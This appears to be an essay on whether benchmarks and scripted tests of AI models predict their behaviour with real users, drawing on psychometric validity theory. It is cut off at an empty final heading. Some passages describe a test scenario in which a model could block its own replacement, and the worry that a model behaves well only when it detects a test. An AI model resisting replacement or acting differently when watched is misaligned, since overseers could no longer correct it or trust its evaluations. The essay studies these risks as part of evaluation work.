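# Do structured tests of AI models predict how they behave with real users? Criterion and ecological validity

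## What a structured test is and what it is used to predict

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. A model will answer almost any request, so nobody can check all its answers before the model is released to the public. Developers and outside researchers check a sample with structured tests. They write a fixed list of prompts or scenarios, give it to the model under specified conditions and score the replies by a specified rule. Many claims about a model's capability, safety or fairness are based on these tests.

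People who read test scores mostly want to predict how a model will do in real use, meaning the conversations and tasks that people start for their own purposes. A hospital that looks up a model's result on medical exam questions, for example, cares about what happens when patients and doctors type their own questions. Whether such a prediction deserves trust is a question of validity, a term from psychological testing. Two kinds of validity matter most here. Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with the outside outcome they ought to predict, and ecological validity is the degree to which the test conditions represent those of real use.

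### The main kinds of test

The simplest structured test is the multiple-choice benchmark, which many developers run to compare their models. An item might ask which vitamin a patient with scurvy lacks and offer four answers. The score is the share of items the model answers correctly, and a few lines of code can compute it.

Questionnaires come from psychology. The researcher asks the model to rate from 1 to 5 how far it agrees with a statement such as "I feel at ease in a room full of strangers", adds up the ratings over a few dozen statements and treats the sum as a measure of extraversion. Other researchers measure political attitudes the same way. The statement about strangers assumes a physical presence that a model doesn't have. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to remove wording that applies only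 to humans and to tie each item to something the model observably does.

A scripted safety scenario puts the model in a made-up situation where it has an opportunity to act unsafely. For example, the prompt might tell the model that it runs backups for a small firm. The model then finds a memo saying it will be replaced on Friday, and a setting that would block the replacement. The researcher runs the scenario a hundred times and counts how often the model changes the setting.

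Agent tasks check whether a model can get something done with tools such as a database or a web browser. In some, a second language model, called the simulated user, plays the customer. Its instructions might be to ask for a refund on a train ticket, hold back the booking number until the agent asks for it, and grow impatient after three questions. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the booking database holds the right entry.

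A refund conversation looks much more like real use than a question about scurvy does, but that resemblance is only a weak reason to trust it more. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a guide for people who test doctors and nurses, compares judging a test by its surface to judging a car's speed by its colour. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) warns that lifelike simulations contain contextual clues of their own, which test takers may respond to for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested.

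### From a score to an effect on people

Take an invented test of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. It has 200 prompts. In each, the user states something false and asks for the model's opinion, and the score is the share of prompts in which the model goes along with the falsehood. A new model scores 3%. Anyone who concludes that the model will leave its users better informed has to accept all of the following:

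1. The model went along with 3% of these 200 falsehoods.
2. It would do about the same with other falsehoods that nobody put in the test.
3. It would still do so inside the product, with the company's own instructions, a web search tool and a memory of earlier chats.
4. It would still do so with real people, who write in their own way and argue back.
5. Those people would hold fewer false beliefs as a result.

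Cook and Hatala describe nearly the same sequence for medical exams. They take it from the test theorist Michael Kane, who lists four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Kane's extrapolation goes from the test setting to real life in a single step. For language models it helps to split that step, because a laboratory can test the exact product without involving any people.

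If each of the four steps after the first has an 80% chance of holding, and the steps are independent, the probability that the whole chain holds is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. These figures are arbitrary, but a chain of individually plausible steps can easily be more likely to fail than to hold.

Even the bare score can be wrong. A model that opens with "Great point" and then corrects the user may count as agreeing if the scoring rule is based on friendly words. Even when the scoring is sound, the result may not generalize to other items. Lin describes a case in which Shapira and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, stories that test whether a reader can keep track of a character's mistaken belief. In one variant, its accuracy was 97.5% when an object lay *in* a box and 0% when the object lay *on* a box. Nobody could have predicted the second score from the first. The model is old,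 and its successors may well pass both versions.

This step can also fail when the test taker has already seen the material. Messick's example is a pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test. The problem is worse for language models, which learn from vast collections of text that may contain the test items and their answers. Researchers call this data contamination. The philosopher Freiesleben (2026) points out in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that the test may then measure memory of the answers instead of the skill.

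Even if every item in a test is sound, the result may not predict how the model behaves in a product. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss experiments in which the examiner changes only the directions, from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer". They argue that if scores change a lot, the test is limited as a measure of a person's typical behaviour. A company that tells its chatbot to be warm and encouraging makes a similar change, so a sycophancy rate measured on the bare model may not hold in the product.

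Real users do not write like test authors. A false claim may emerge over forty messages, partly hidden in a story about a quarrel with a sister, and the user may leave out the one detail that would have let the model recognize it as false. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a method for studying AI in everyday work, dismisses prompt-response tests as "sterile" because they leave out real workflows. That argument supports field studies, which observe the model with real people, but it does not measure how much the omission matters, and for some outcomes it may matter little.

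Cook and Hatala illustrate the effect on people with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with the disease. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it often reads high in men without cancer, leads to needless biopsies and anxiety, and finds cancers whose treatment often does not improve the outcome. A chatbot could likewise correct every falsehood put to it while its users go on believing them. Finding out requires comparing people who have the chatbot with people who do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) separates two questions about such trials: whether access to the AI caused the difference, and to whom and where the finding applies. A well-run trial on students can answer the first question without showing whether the finding applies to pensioners.

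Test reports often don't spell out this chain. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), benchmark documentation can leave even the definition of the measured property implicit. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a report format that asks developers to explain how measured performance connects to real-world performance and where the connection is uncertain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of safety evidence, grades the evidence on questions such as whether a test covers the whole property at issue, whether its setting differs from deployment, and whether the researchers checked if the model could tell it was being tested. The review calls a claim "speculative" if even one grade is insufficient. That rule seems right, because strong evidence for one step in the chain cannot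 make up for insufficient evidence for another.

### Reliability

A test is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when someone repeats it or rewords it trivially. Lin names three forms of reliability that matter for language models: agreement between repeated runs of the same prompts, agreement between prompts that mean the same thing, and agreement among items meant to measure the same property. A test can be reliable in one of these ways but not another. For example, most models have a temperature setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At a temperature of zero, a model will repeat itself almost exactly when given the same prompt, but changing a label may still change its answers. Lin cites Oh and Demberg, who found that moral judgements shifted dramatically with changes as small as replacing "Case 1" with "(A)".

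A test's reliability limits how well it can predict an outcome. In classical test theory, an observed score is *X = T + E*, where *T* is the average score the test taker would get over endless repetitions and *E* is random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in *X* that comes from *T*. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the correlation between test and outcome cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.36 cannot correlate above 0.6 with any outcome.

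Consistent scores do not make a test valid. A model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark will get the same high score every time. Questionnaires have a subtler version of this problem. Sühr and colleagues found models that agreed both with "I am an introvert" and with "I am an extrovert". If a model consistently tends to agree with statements, a researcher who looked only at the introvert items would mistake it for an introvert. Human tests have the same weakness. Cronbach and Meehl mention a reasoning test on which scores depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item said.

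Unstable scores can also reflect a real property of the model. Cronbach and Meehl note that whether a stable score is desirable depends on the theory of the property being measured. If a model's behaviour changes with small changes of wording, real users will encounter that variation too, because they phrase requests differently. In that case, researchers do better to sample many wordings and report the spread of scores than to look for one prompt that gives a stable score.

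### Construct validity and three accounts of it

A test is usually named after a property, such as reasoning, honesty or extraversion. Psychologists call this property a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. Cronbach and Meehl show when a forecaster can ignore construct validity. Suppose that scores on some test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation is enough to predict sweating under those conditions. But a counsellor has to predict behaviour in new situations, for which nobody has computed a correlation, and then it matters whether X measures proneness to anxiety or, say, academic ambition. Users of language models are mostly in the counsellor's position. They use a model for tasks that no test covered and assume that a model with a good score for honesty will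 be honest there too.

What it takes to justify that step is a matter of dispute, and researchers now apply three accounts from psychology to language models.

Cronbach and Meehl's answer was the nomological network, a set of laws linking a construct to observable behaviour and to other constructs. In their example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern suggests that X measures anxiety rather than ambition. Freiesleben thinks this is the best framework for claims about what language models can do, and he wants researchers to draw up the network before they write any test. His example for reasoning comes from human psychology. It defines reasoning as a weighted combination of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, that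 should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers would then build a test for each task, combine the scores and check whether the correlations across many models match the network. Before anyone used the combined score to choose a model for filling in tax forms, researchers would also have to show that the score correlates strongly with skill at that task.

This programme has a poor record in psychology. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers carry it out, and Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, reports relative consensus that nobody has yet identified such a network in education or the social sciences. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas extra tests on the same model are easy to run. That is a fair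 point about relating tests to one another, but relating a test to real use still requires real users and remains difficult. Freiesleben also concedes that when the correlations differ from what the theory predicts, the data don't show whether the test or the theory is at fault.

Messick argued that validity is "not a property of the test" but of the meaning of its scores, and that it includes the consequences of acting on them. He named two threats to validity: a test may be too narrow for its construct, or it may also measure something unrelated, as when difficult prose lowers a poor reader's history score. Kane turned this view into a procedure. The tester first writes down the intended interpretation and use of the scores, along with every assumption they rely on, and then gathers evidence on the most doubtful assumptions. Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka adapted the procedure to machine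 learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Someone who wanted to make predictions from the sycophancy test would have to state the product, users and outcome in advance, and would probably focus on testing whether results from single messages hold in long conversations. Applied strictly, this approach demands a lot of evidence, because Cook and Hatala hold that evidence applies only to the purpose, setting and group in which it was collected, and each new version of a language model is arguably a new test taker. Freiesleben objects that the approach offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means for a model.

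*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the third account, in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Even a strong correlation doesn't establish this. For a language model, the account requires evidence that something inside the model produces its test answers, and a forecaster would also want to know that the same thing is at work in real use. The most obvious source of such evidence is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output. Freiesleben judges that it has so far isolated mainly narrow things, such as the handling of addition or of the Golden Gate Bridge, and nothing as broad as reasoning. He may be too quick to set the account aside for that reason, because a known mechanism would support predictions about untested conditions,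 which the counsellor has no basis for making. However, people have to decide whether to deploy a model before such a mechanism is known.

Kane's version seems the most practical of the three for the question of real use, if only because it treats the step from test to real use as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Freiesleben allows that the accounts may complement one another. Some forecasts need none of the three. Lin distinguishes claims about a model's psychology from claims that it does a particular job, and requires much less of the latter. For example, a clinic that wants a model to sort referral letters by urgency can take a few hundred letters that its staff have already sorted and count how often the model agrees.

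## Criterion validity: whether scores track an outcome that matters

The clinic with the referral letters is doing the simplest check of criterion validity, using its staff's sorting as the criterion. This is concurrent validity, because the scores and the criterion both exist at the time of the check. If the clinic stored the model's ratings today and waited three months to see which patients had needed urgent care, it would be checking predictive validity. Nobody could adjust those ratings, even unconsciously, to fit an outcome that hadn't happened yet.

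In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared quality ratings of sales conversations on a Chinese matchmaking platform with records of which customers paid. They avoid the word "predictive" because the ratings and the sales come from the same conversations.

The usual summary of such a comparison is the validity coefficient, the correlation between scores and criterion across a set of units, such as models. It runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the points lie along a straight line, and Spearman's *ρ* uses only their rank order. If the scores and the criterion both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models also does better on the criterion is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. For a coefficient of 0.5, that is only about two in three, compared with one in two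 for a coin toss.

Researchers who work on language models often use these terms differently. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats criterion validity as correlation with tests for similar phenomena. Freiesleben uses concurrent validity to mean agreement between two benchmarks built independently to measure the same skill. A benchmark can meet either standard without anyone having observed a user. Two tests can also agree because they share a flaw, such as a multiple-choice format that rewards guessing tricks.

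### Ranking, direction and rate

A test that "predicts" real behaviour can rank models correctly, show whether a behaviour will become more or less common from one version to the next, or estimate how often the behaviour will occur. A test can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

Suppose a developer forecasts that its new model will insult the user in 1 conversation per 100,000, invent a legal case in 2 and give dangerous medical advice in 4. After release, the rates are 10, 20 and 40. Every forecast was too low by a factor of ten, but the correlation between forecast and outcome is still 1, because multiplying every forecast by the same number doesn't change a correlation. The forecasts ranked the three behaviors perfectly but were poorly calibrated, meaning that the predicted rates didn't match the observed ones. With 50 million conversations a day, the developer expected 2,000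 daily cases of dangerous medical advice and got 20,000.

If the error were always tenfold, the developer could multiply new forecasts by that factor. But the developer would need real observations from at least one release to learn the factor, and would have to assume that it will be the same for a model nobody has used yet.

A test can also predict each model's rate accurately but fail to distinguish between models. If five models have real rates between 9 and 11 per 100,000 and a test predicts 10 for each, every forecast is off by about a tenth at most, but the test is useless for choosing among them. A test may also rank twenty assorted models well but fail to predict whether the next update to one of them will make it worse, because successive versions of a model often differ much less than models from different companies do.

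Some of these failures arise in the scoring. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) studied safety tests in which one language model, the judge, grades another's replies, and compared small judges with a much stronger one. The smallest judge gave a pass or a "low" severity to 44% of the cases that the strong judge had rated critical or high. The two larger local judges did so in about 10% of cases, and the strong judge disagreed with itself in 4%. They conclude that rank correlation is the wrong measure of a judge, since a judge can rank models correctly while downgrading severe failures. Because they used another model as the reference instead of human experts, 44% is the rate of disagreement with a stronger judge and may not be the true miss rate.

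Which of the three matters depends on the decision. A company choosing between two chatbots needs the ranking, a developer about to ship an update needs the direction, and a regulator setting a maximum rate of harm needs the rate.

### What the correlation is taken over

The same data can give a high validity coefficient across one set of units and a low one across another. The units may be models, successive versions of one model, behaviours, test items or single conversations. The invented figures below are rates per 100,000 conversations for two models.

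| Behaviour | Model A, test | Model A, real use | Model B, test | Model B, real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Invents a source | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Agrees with a false claim | 200 | 300 | 300 | 200 |

A developer could truthfully report a correlation of about 0.98, on a logarithmic scale, across the six pairs of test and real rates. But the test identifies the wrong model as the worse one for every behaviour. B looks 50% worse than A in the test, while A is 50% worse than B in real use. The correlation is high because insults are rare and agreement is common for both models, which most people would have guessed without a test. To find out whether a test can tell models apart, a researcher has to compute the correlation across models, separately for each behaviour.

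Researchers can also use test items as the units of analysis, to check whether models fail the same kinds of question in the test as in use. The result helps the test's author improve it but doesn't help anyone choose a model.

Chen and colleagues' main sample was 60 conversations between human consultants and parents who wanted to find a spouse for an adult child. Of these, 25 ended in a purchase. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The overall rating had a correlation of 0.27 with purchase. The correlation was 0.37 for finding out what the parent needed, 0.35 for well-judged pacing, and 0.02 for remembering earlier parts of the conversation. These results come from human consultants' conversations, so we can't tell from them whether the same ratings would rank five AI sales agents correctly.

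Their pilot study shows how mixing human and AI sellers can mislead. Across 14 conversations, ten of them with an AI agent, those that ended without a sale had a higher average quality score than those that ended in one, 2.70 against 2.48. This mostly reflected a difference between the AI and the humans. The AI agent scored well on qualities such as memory but made no sales. Human consultants made all three, but the researchers had drawn their conversations from completed transactions, which favoured them. Among human consultants alone, quality and sales were positively related.

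### Few models and noisy measurements

When the unit of analysis is the model, the sample is usually small. Suppose a study of 16 models finds *r* = 0.5. Fisher's method gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.80. It converts the correlation to *z* = arctanh(0.5) = 0.549, which has a standard error of 1/√(16 − 3) = 0.277. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.006 and 1.093, which are then converted back to correlations. The result is compatible with anything from a nearly worthless test to an excellent one. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side would take about 220 models.

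Even this is optimistic, because Fisher's formula assumes independent observations, and models from one developer share training data and methods. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 models, a large number for this kind of work, but they came from only six families. If models in a family behave alike, these 23 provide less information than 23 unrelated models would.

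Measurement error then pulls the expected correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. The previous section gave the limit that an unreliable test sets, and an unreliable criterion does the same damage. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation is

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion).

If a test score and an outcome have a true correlation of 0.7 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the expected observed correlation is 0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.6), or 0.485. A fairly strong relation can therefore look weak when the measurements are noisy. Data from real use are noisy, especially for rare events. If a model fails on average once per 100,000 conversations and a team reviews 100,000 of them, there is a 37% chance that the team finds no failures.

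Researchers can reverse the formula, dividing 0.485 by √0.48 to recover 0.7. Whether they should depends on how the result will be used. Psychologists who study hiring usually correct for error in the criterion but not in the test, because an employer has to use the test as it is. The same applies to anyone who relies on a model's actual test score, so the relevant figure for them would be 0.7 × √0.8, or about 0.63.

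The correction also requires the right measure of reliability. In a 2023 article on hiring tests, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues advise employers to use the agreement between different raters, because the main source of error in a performance rating is one supervisor's idiosyncratic view. The same advice applies to AI judges, since one judge run twice on the same transcript may give almost identical scores, which would hide any idiosyncrasy in its scoring.

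### Comparing only the best models

Correlations shrink when everyone in the sample has similar scores. Height helps in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it predicts much less than it would in a school gym. Psychologists call this range restriction. If *u* is the standard deviation of test scores in the narrow group divided by the standard deviation in the full group, then

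*r*(narrow) = *u* × *r* / √(1 + *r*² × (*u*² − 1)).

Suppose a test correlates 0.7 with real performance across all models on the market, whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The scores of the ten best have a standard deviation of 8, so *u* = 8/20 = 0.4. The correlation among those ten is then 0.28/√(1 − 0.41), or about 0.37, even though the test is the same. This reduction affects studies that compare only frontier models, the most capable ones available, even when the papers don't mention it. It is severe on a benchmark where every leading model scores between 95% and 98%. The formula assumes that the relation between scores and performance is a straight line with equal scatter all along it, and that models are selected into the narrow group by their test scores.

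The sample of models can also make a test look better than it will be in use. Gevers and Daelemans included models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and across that range large models tend to beat small ones at many things. Their results for the top models are more useful to anyone choosing among the leaders. They compared the three best models on each commonsense benchmark with the three best on tasks that ought to need common sense, and measured overlap as the number of shared models divided by the number of distinct models in the two lists. The average overlap never exceeded 0.25. One shared model gives 0.2, and random lists would average about 0.08. Models also moved six places on average between the two rankings, compared with between seven and eight if the 23 models were shuffled at random.

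The matchmaking study has a similar problem. Only 319 of the platform's 59,316 conversations, about 0.5%, ended in a verified purchase, and the researchers deliberately sampled a much higher share of buyers. This is sensible when sales are so rare, but a correlation depends on how evenly the sample is split between buyers and non-buyers. If the same gap in quality between them held across the whole platform, the correlation would fall from 0.27 to about 0.04.

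An employer sees the job performance only of the people it hired, so a validation study usually covers a narrower range of scores than the applicant pool. The range-restriction correction, which dates from 1903, adjusts for this, but psychologists still disagree about when to use it. In an influential 1998 summary, Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of cognitive ability tests for predicting job performance at 0.51, after corrections. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accept the correction formula but think researchers have often used the wrong numbers in it.

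Sackett and colleagues argue that the correction for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among people hired than among applicants, should depend on how those people were hired. If an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, the standard deviation of scores among those hired falls to 0.60 of its value among applicants. If it hires the top half by an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation falls only to 0.92. Most validation studies test current employees who were hired on some other basis, so restriction in them is probably mild. Researchers nevertheless corrected these studies with factors taken from the minority in which employers had hired by the test. In one European review that did this, corrections raised the validity from an observed 0.29 to 0.62, though part of the increase came from correcting for unreliable criteria. Sackett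 and colleagues prefer not to correct for range restriction when nobody has a sound estimate of it. This gives them a validity of 0.31 for cognitive ability tests, and their 2023 article cites an analysis of studies from this century that found 0.23.

Critics reply that range restriction can be present even when information about it is missing. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, note that *u* tends to be around 0.7 for cognitive tests and 0.9 for personality tests, so omitting the correction understates the validity of cognitive tests more. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, add that a ranking of hiring methods means little when only some of its figures are corrected. They want every method treated the same way, with a check on how far the results depend on the assumptions.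 *A reply to commentaries* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023), by the original team, favours correction whenever the necessary information exists. The argument was still going on when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) defended the continued use of cognitive tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

Sackett's side has the better case on borrowed correction factors, and Bobko's on rankings. Much of the dispute disappears for language models, because a researcher can easily run a public benchmark on every available model, including those with no data from real use. An employer, by contrast, can't recover the scores of people who never took its test.

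The remaining choice is which group of models the coefficient should describe. A company choosing among the five leading models needs the coefficient for models like those, however low it is, and correcting it would mislead the company. Someone screening everything on the market needs the coefficient for the full range. Oh and colleagues mention regression slopes as an alternative in a footnote because, unlike correlations, they are unaffected by restriction if models were selected directly on the test score or if the test has no measurement error. A finding such as "ten more points go with three fewer errors per thousand answers" would then hold in both groups, although the estimate from a narrow sample would be less precise.

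### Deficient and contaminated criteria

A criterion is deficient if it leaves out part of the outcome that matters. Purchases are a deficient criterion for the quality of a matchmaking conversation, since parents can pay between 469 and 1,688 yuan for a service that does nothing for their child. In the pilot, one customer bought the service and then lost all trust in it. Chen and colleagues left the conversation out of the analysis because they couldn't say whether it was a success. If they had optimised an AI agent for purchases alone, that conversation would have counted as a complete success. Users' votes for the answer they prefer can also be deficient, if people like an answer that later turns out to be wrong.

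Hiring research has long had this problem. Most of its validity coefficients use supervisors' ratings as the criterion. Sackett and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to critics that these ratings may be deficient and that researchers know little about what they measure. The coefficient of 0.31 for cognitive ability is therefore a correlation with supervisors' opinions, and the correlation with actual job performance could be higher or lower.

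A contaminated criterion includes something that doesn't belong to the outcome. This is most misleading when the same thing also affects the test. Suppose one AI judge scores both a benchmark and a sample of real conversations, and it gives longer answers higher scores. If a quarter of the variance in each set of scores comes from this bias, the two sets will correlate 0.25 even if they have nothing else in common. A researcher would report modest criterion validity, although the correlation came entirely from the judge's bias toward length.

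Gautam and colleagues varied the model under test, the judge and the model that played the user, and estimated how much each contributed to the safety scores. The tested model's contribution was 0.52, the simulated user's 0.28 and the judge's 0.25, on a scale where 1 would mean that a factor explained all the variance left over by the other two. If a study uses the same simulated user and judge for both the test and the criterion, part of their influence will appear as agreement between test and outcome.

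The researchers in the matchmaking pilot had no access to payment records, so they measured the outcome by how far the customer's trust had developed. They used Claude to annotate the stages of trust, and a Claude model also rated quality. The main study replaced this outcome with actual payments, which no judge can influence. The outcome may still affect the quality scores, a risk in any concurrent study that scores whole transcripts, because a judge that sees the customer agree to pay may rate the earlier pacing more highly. Cutting each transcript off before the price comes up would guard against this.

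### Whether the test beats a simple guess

A test can track a good criterion without predicting it any better than people could from information they already have. The improvement a test adds over that information is called its incremental validity. Suppose rates of some misbehaviour fell in 16 of a developer's last 20 updates. Always predicting a fall would have been right 80% of the time, so a test that gets the direction right in 75% of cases would be less accurate than making that same prediction every time.

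A capability benchmark may predict success on other tasks only because it reflects general ability, since large, recent models tend to do well at most things. Gevers and Daelemans tried to separate general ability from common sense. They compared models' scores on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, in which a model might have to choose the plausible continuation of an everyday scene, with their scores on eight other tasks that should draw on the same knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or a character's mistaken belief. After they controlled for model size, model family and scores on three unrelated tests, and corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the remaining correlations was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence for or against the benchmarks, because 23 models are too few for so many controls and some of the estimates stayed large.

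In a second analysis, closer to practical forecasting, the researchers fitted a prediction rule on five families of models and applied it to the sixth, repeating this for each family. They measured accuracy by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On tracking mistaken beliefs, adding the commonsense scores raised *R*² from about −0.28 to 0.48. The negative baseline means that model size and the unrelated tests had predicted worse than the average. On a task about whether a sequence of physical events is possible, *R*² rose from about 0.04 to 0.45, a smaller but more convincing gain. For sarcasm, and for a task on what speakers feel and intend, every version of the rule did worse than guessing the average.

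So these benchmarks do add information for a few tasks. But all eight criteria were also structured tests, and the researchers scored them as multiple choice, like the benchmarks, which should make agreement easier to find. If a benchmark can't predict a related test in the same format, there is little reason to expect it to predict conversations with users.

Revising a benchmark doesn't necessarily make it a better predictor either. One of the four, WinoGrande, tests whether a model can tell which person or thing an ambiguous word refers to. Its scores correlated at 0.88 with scores on the mistaken-belief task, but those of a paraphrased version, intended to remove known weaknesses, correlated at 0.35. The other revised benchmarks predicted about as well as their originals. The paraphrases may measure something different, or the original may share some quirk with the task, but the data aren't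 enough to tell which.

A test's incremental validity also depends on which other measures are available and how the validity figures are corrected. In their 2023 article, Sackett and colleagues consider six hiring methods, including a cognitive ability test. Dropping that test cut the validity of the whole set from 0.66 to 0.46 with the older validity figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the revised ones.

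### The objection that a model has nothing at stake

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, doubt that criterion validity carries over directly to language models. They start from surveys in which economists ask people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner river. In that field, criterion validity means that stated values match real payments. A model never pays, so Alexander and Kling find "no direct analogue" and suggest checking instead whether a model's statements match its actions.

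The researchers had no criterion, so they tested whether the answers were coherent. They gave six models a published survey on water quality and had each model advise a household of four on whether to vote for an improvement that would cost it between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax. If the answers are coherent, support should fall as the tax rises, and the amount a household is willing to pay should rise with its income and with the size of the improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the older models, recommended a yes vote in all 600 of its first-round answers for a household with an income of $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000. In an earlier round, when the researchers asked for the most that a somewhat richer household should pay, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every coherence test that the researchers could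 score.

Although coherent, the newest models' valuations averaged about four and six times those of the people in the original survey at the same income, and they rose faster with income than people's valuations usually do. Tests of coherence alone can't detect that models have the direction right but are far from the human level. The human figures are also answers to a hypothetical question, so they can't show what a household would really pay.

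The objection holds for one criterion, the respondent's own payment. In economics, a payment reveals what people value, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to answer honestly. Neither applies to a model that has no money. But criterion validity doesn't require the thing being tested to have a stake in the result. A blood sample has no such stake, yet the PSA test has criterion validity to the degree that its readings agree with later findings of cancer. In the water survey, the model is an adviser, and the household would pay the tax. A researcher could ask households that took the advice whether, a few years later, they would vote the same way again.

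That criterion would be deficient, since people can be content with a bad decision, and for questions of value there may be no agreed outcome to replace it. This difficulty comes from the question and would be the same for a human adviser. For sycophancy, medical errors or failed refunds, someone can count the outcomes.

Alexander and Kling propose a useful but narrower substitute. A researcher might ask a model whether it would ever block its own replacement, then put it in charge of the backup system from the scripted scenario and see what it does. This compares the model's words with its actions, but both come from structured tests, so researchers still need to check the result against real use. Alexander and Kling's concern about stakes matters more here, because a model that can tell a test from the real thing may behave well only in the test. In that case, even a close match between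 its words and its actions in the test would not predict what it does for users.

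## Ecological validity: whether test conditions stand for real use

Computing a validity coefficient requires data on what happened to users, which often nobody has collected. Without it, people tend to judge a test by its conditions, and they expect the results to carry over if the prompts read like real messages and the model runs inside the real product. Most researchers now call this resemblance to real use ecological validity. The psychologist who coined the term meant something quite different, and his ideas are more useful for judging a test than the modern meaning is.

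### Brunswik's two ideas

Egon Brunswik studied how people and animals use observable cues to judge things they can't observe. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) illustrates his theory with a judge's decision on bail. The judge wants to know whether the defendant will abscond, but sees only cues such as the defendant's age, the alleged offence and ties to the community. None of these is fully dependable, since some defendants with a permanent home abscond and some without one don't. Brunswik defined a cue's ecological validity as its correlation with the thing it signals, across the cases that occur in a given environment.

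For anyone choosing a language model, a benchmark score is a cue of this kind. Its ecological validity in Brunswik's sense would be its correlation with what happens to users, which is the validity coefficient from the previous section. A cue doesn't have to resemble what it predicts. Community ties, for example, look nothing like absconding but may predict it well.

Brunswik's demand for realistic experiments was a separate idea, which he called representative design. *Representative Design*, a short essay by his student Kenneth Hammond (1998), gives the basic rule that researchers may generalise only to circumstances they have sampled. Psychologists applied this rule to people but not to situations, and Brunswik accused them of a double standard. For example, to study how well people judge one another's character, researchers would show the same person to between fifty and several hundred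 judges, then generalise from that one case to judging people in general.

Researchers can easily make the same mistake with language models. A researcher who runs the backup-system scenario a hundred times has sampled the model's behaviour in only one situation. From those runs, the researcher can estimate the rate of a behaviour in that scenario to within about ten percentage points. Ten thousand more runs would narrow the margin, but they wouldn't show what the model does if the memo comes from a friendly colleague or the replacement is a year away.

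In a 1944 study, Brunswik tried to meet his own standard. Over four weeks, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This gave 180 situations that no researcher had picked. Brunswik distrusted the usual design, which crosses every level of one variable with every level of another, because it creates combinations that never occur. A set of medical test cases that crossed every age with every complaint would include a six-year-old with menopause symptoms and give that case as much weight as a toddler with a fever.

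Critics asked how anyone could sample situations in practice. Hammond expected recordings to make this feasible, since a researcher can replay old radar images to a weather forecaster. Anyone with access to logs of past conversations can likewise replay them to an AI model.

Defining the population of situations that the sample should represent is harder. Brunswik conceded that he had not defined one precisely in the 1944 study. A developer who samples last year's chatbot conversations at least knows where they came from. But people bring different requests to a better model, so the sample may misrepresent how they will use the next one.

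Hammond also developed a less demanding method: constructing cases with the same statistical structure as real ones. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1987 study in which he and others asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 highways from ten features, such as lane width. Most of the values came from highway records, so the features varied together as they do on real roads. A test author could similarly write prompts whose length, language and missing details vary together as they do in users' messages. The author would still have to decide which features to reproduce, because no one can match them all.

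### Resemblance to everyday life

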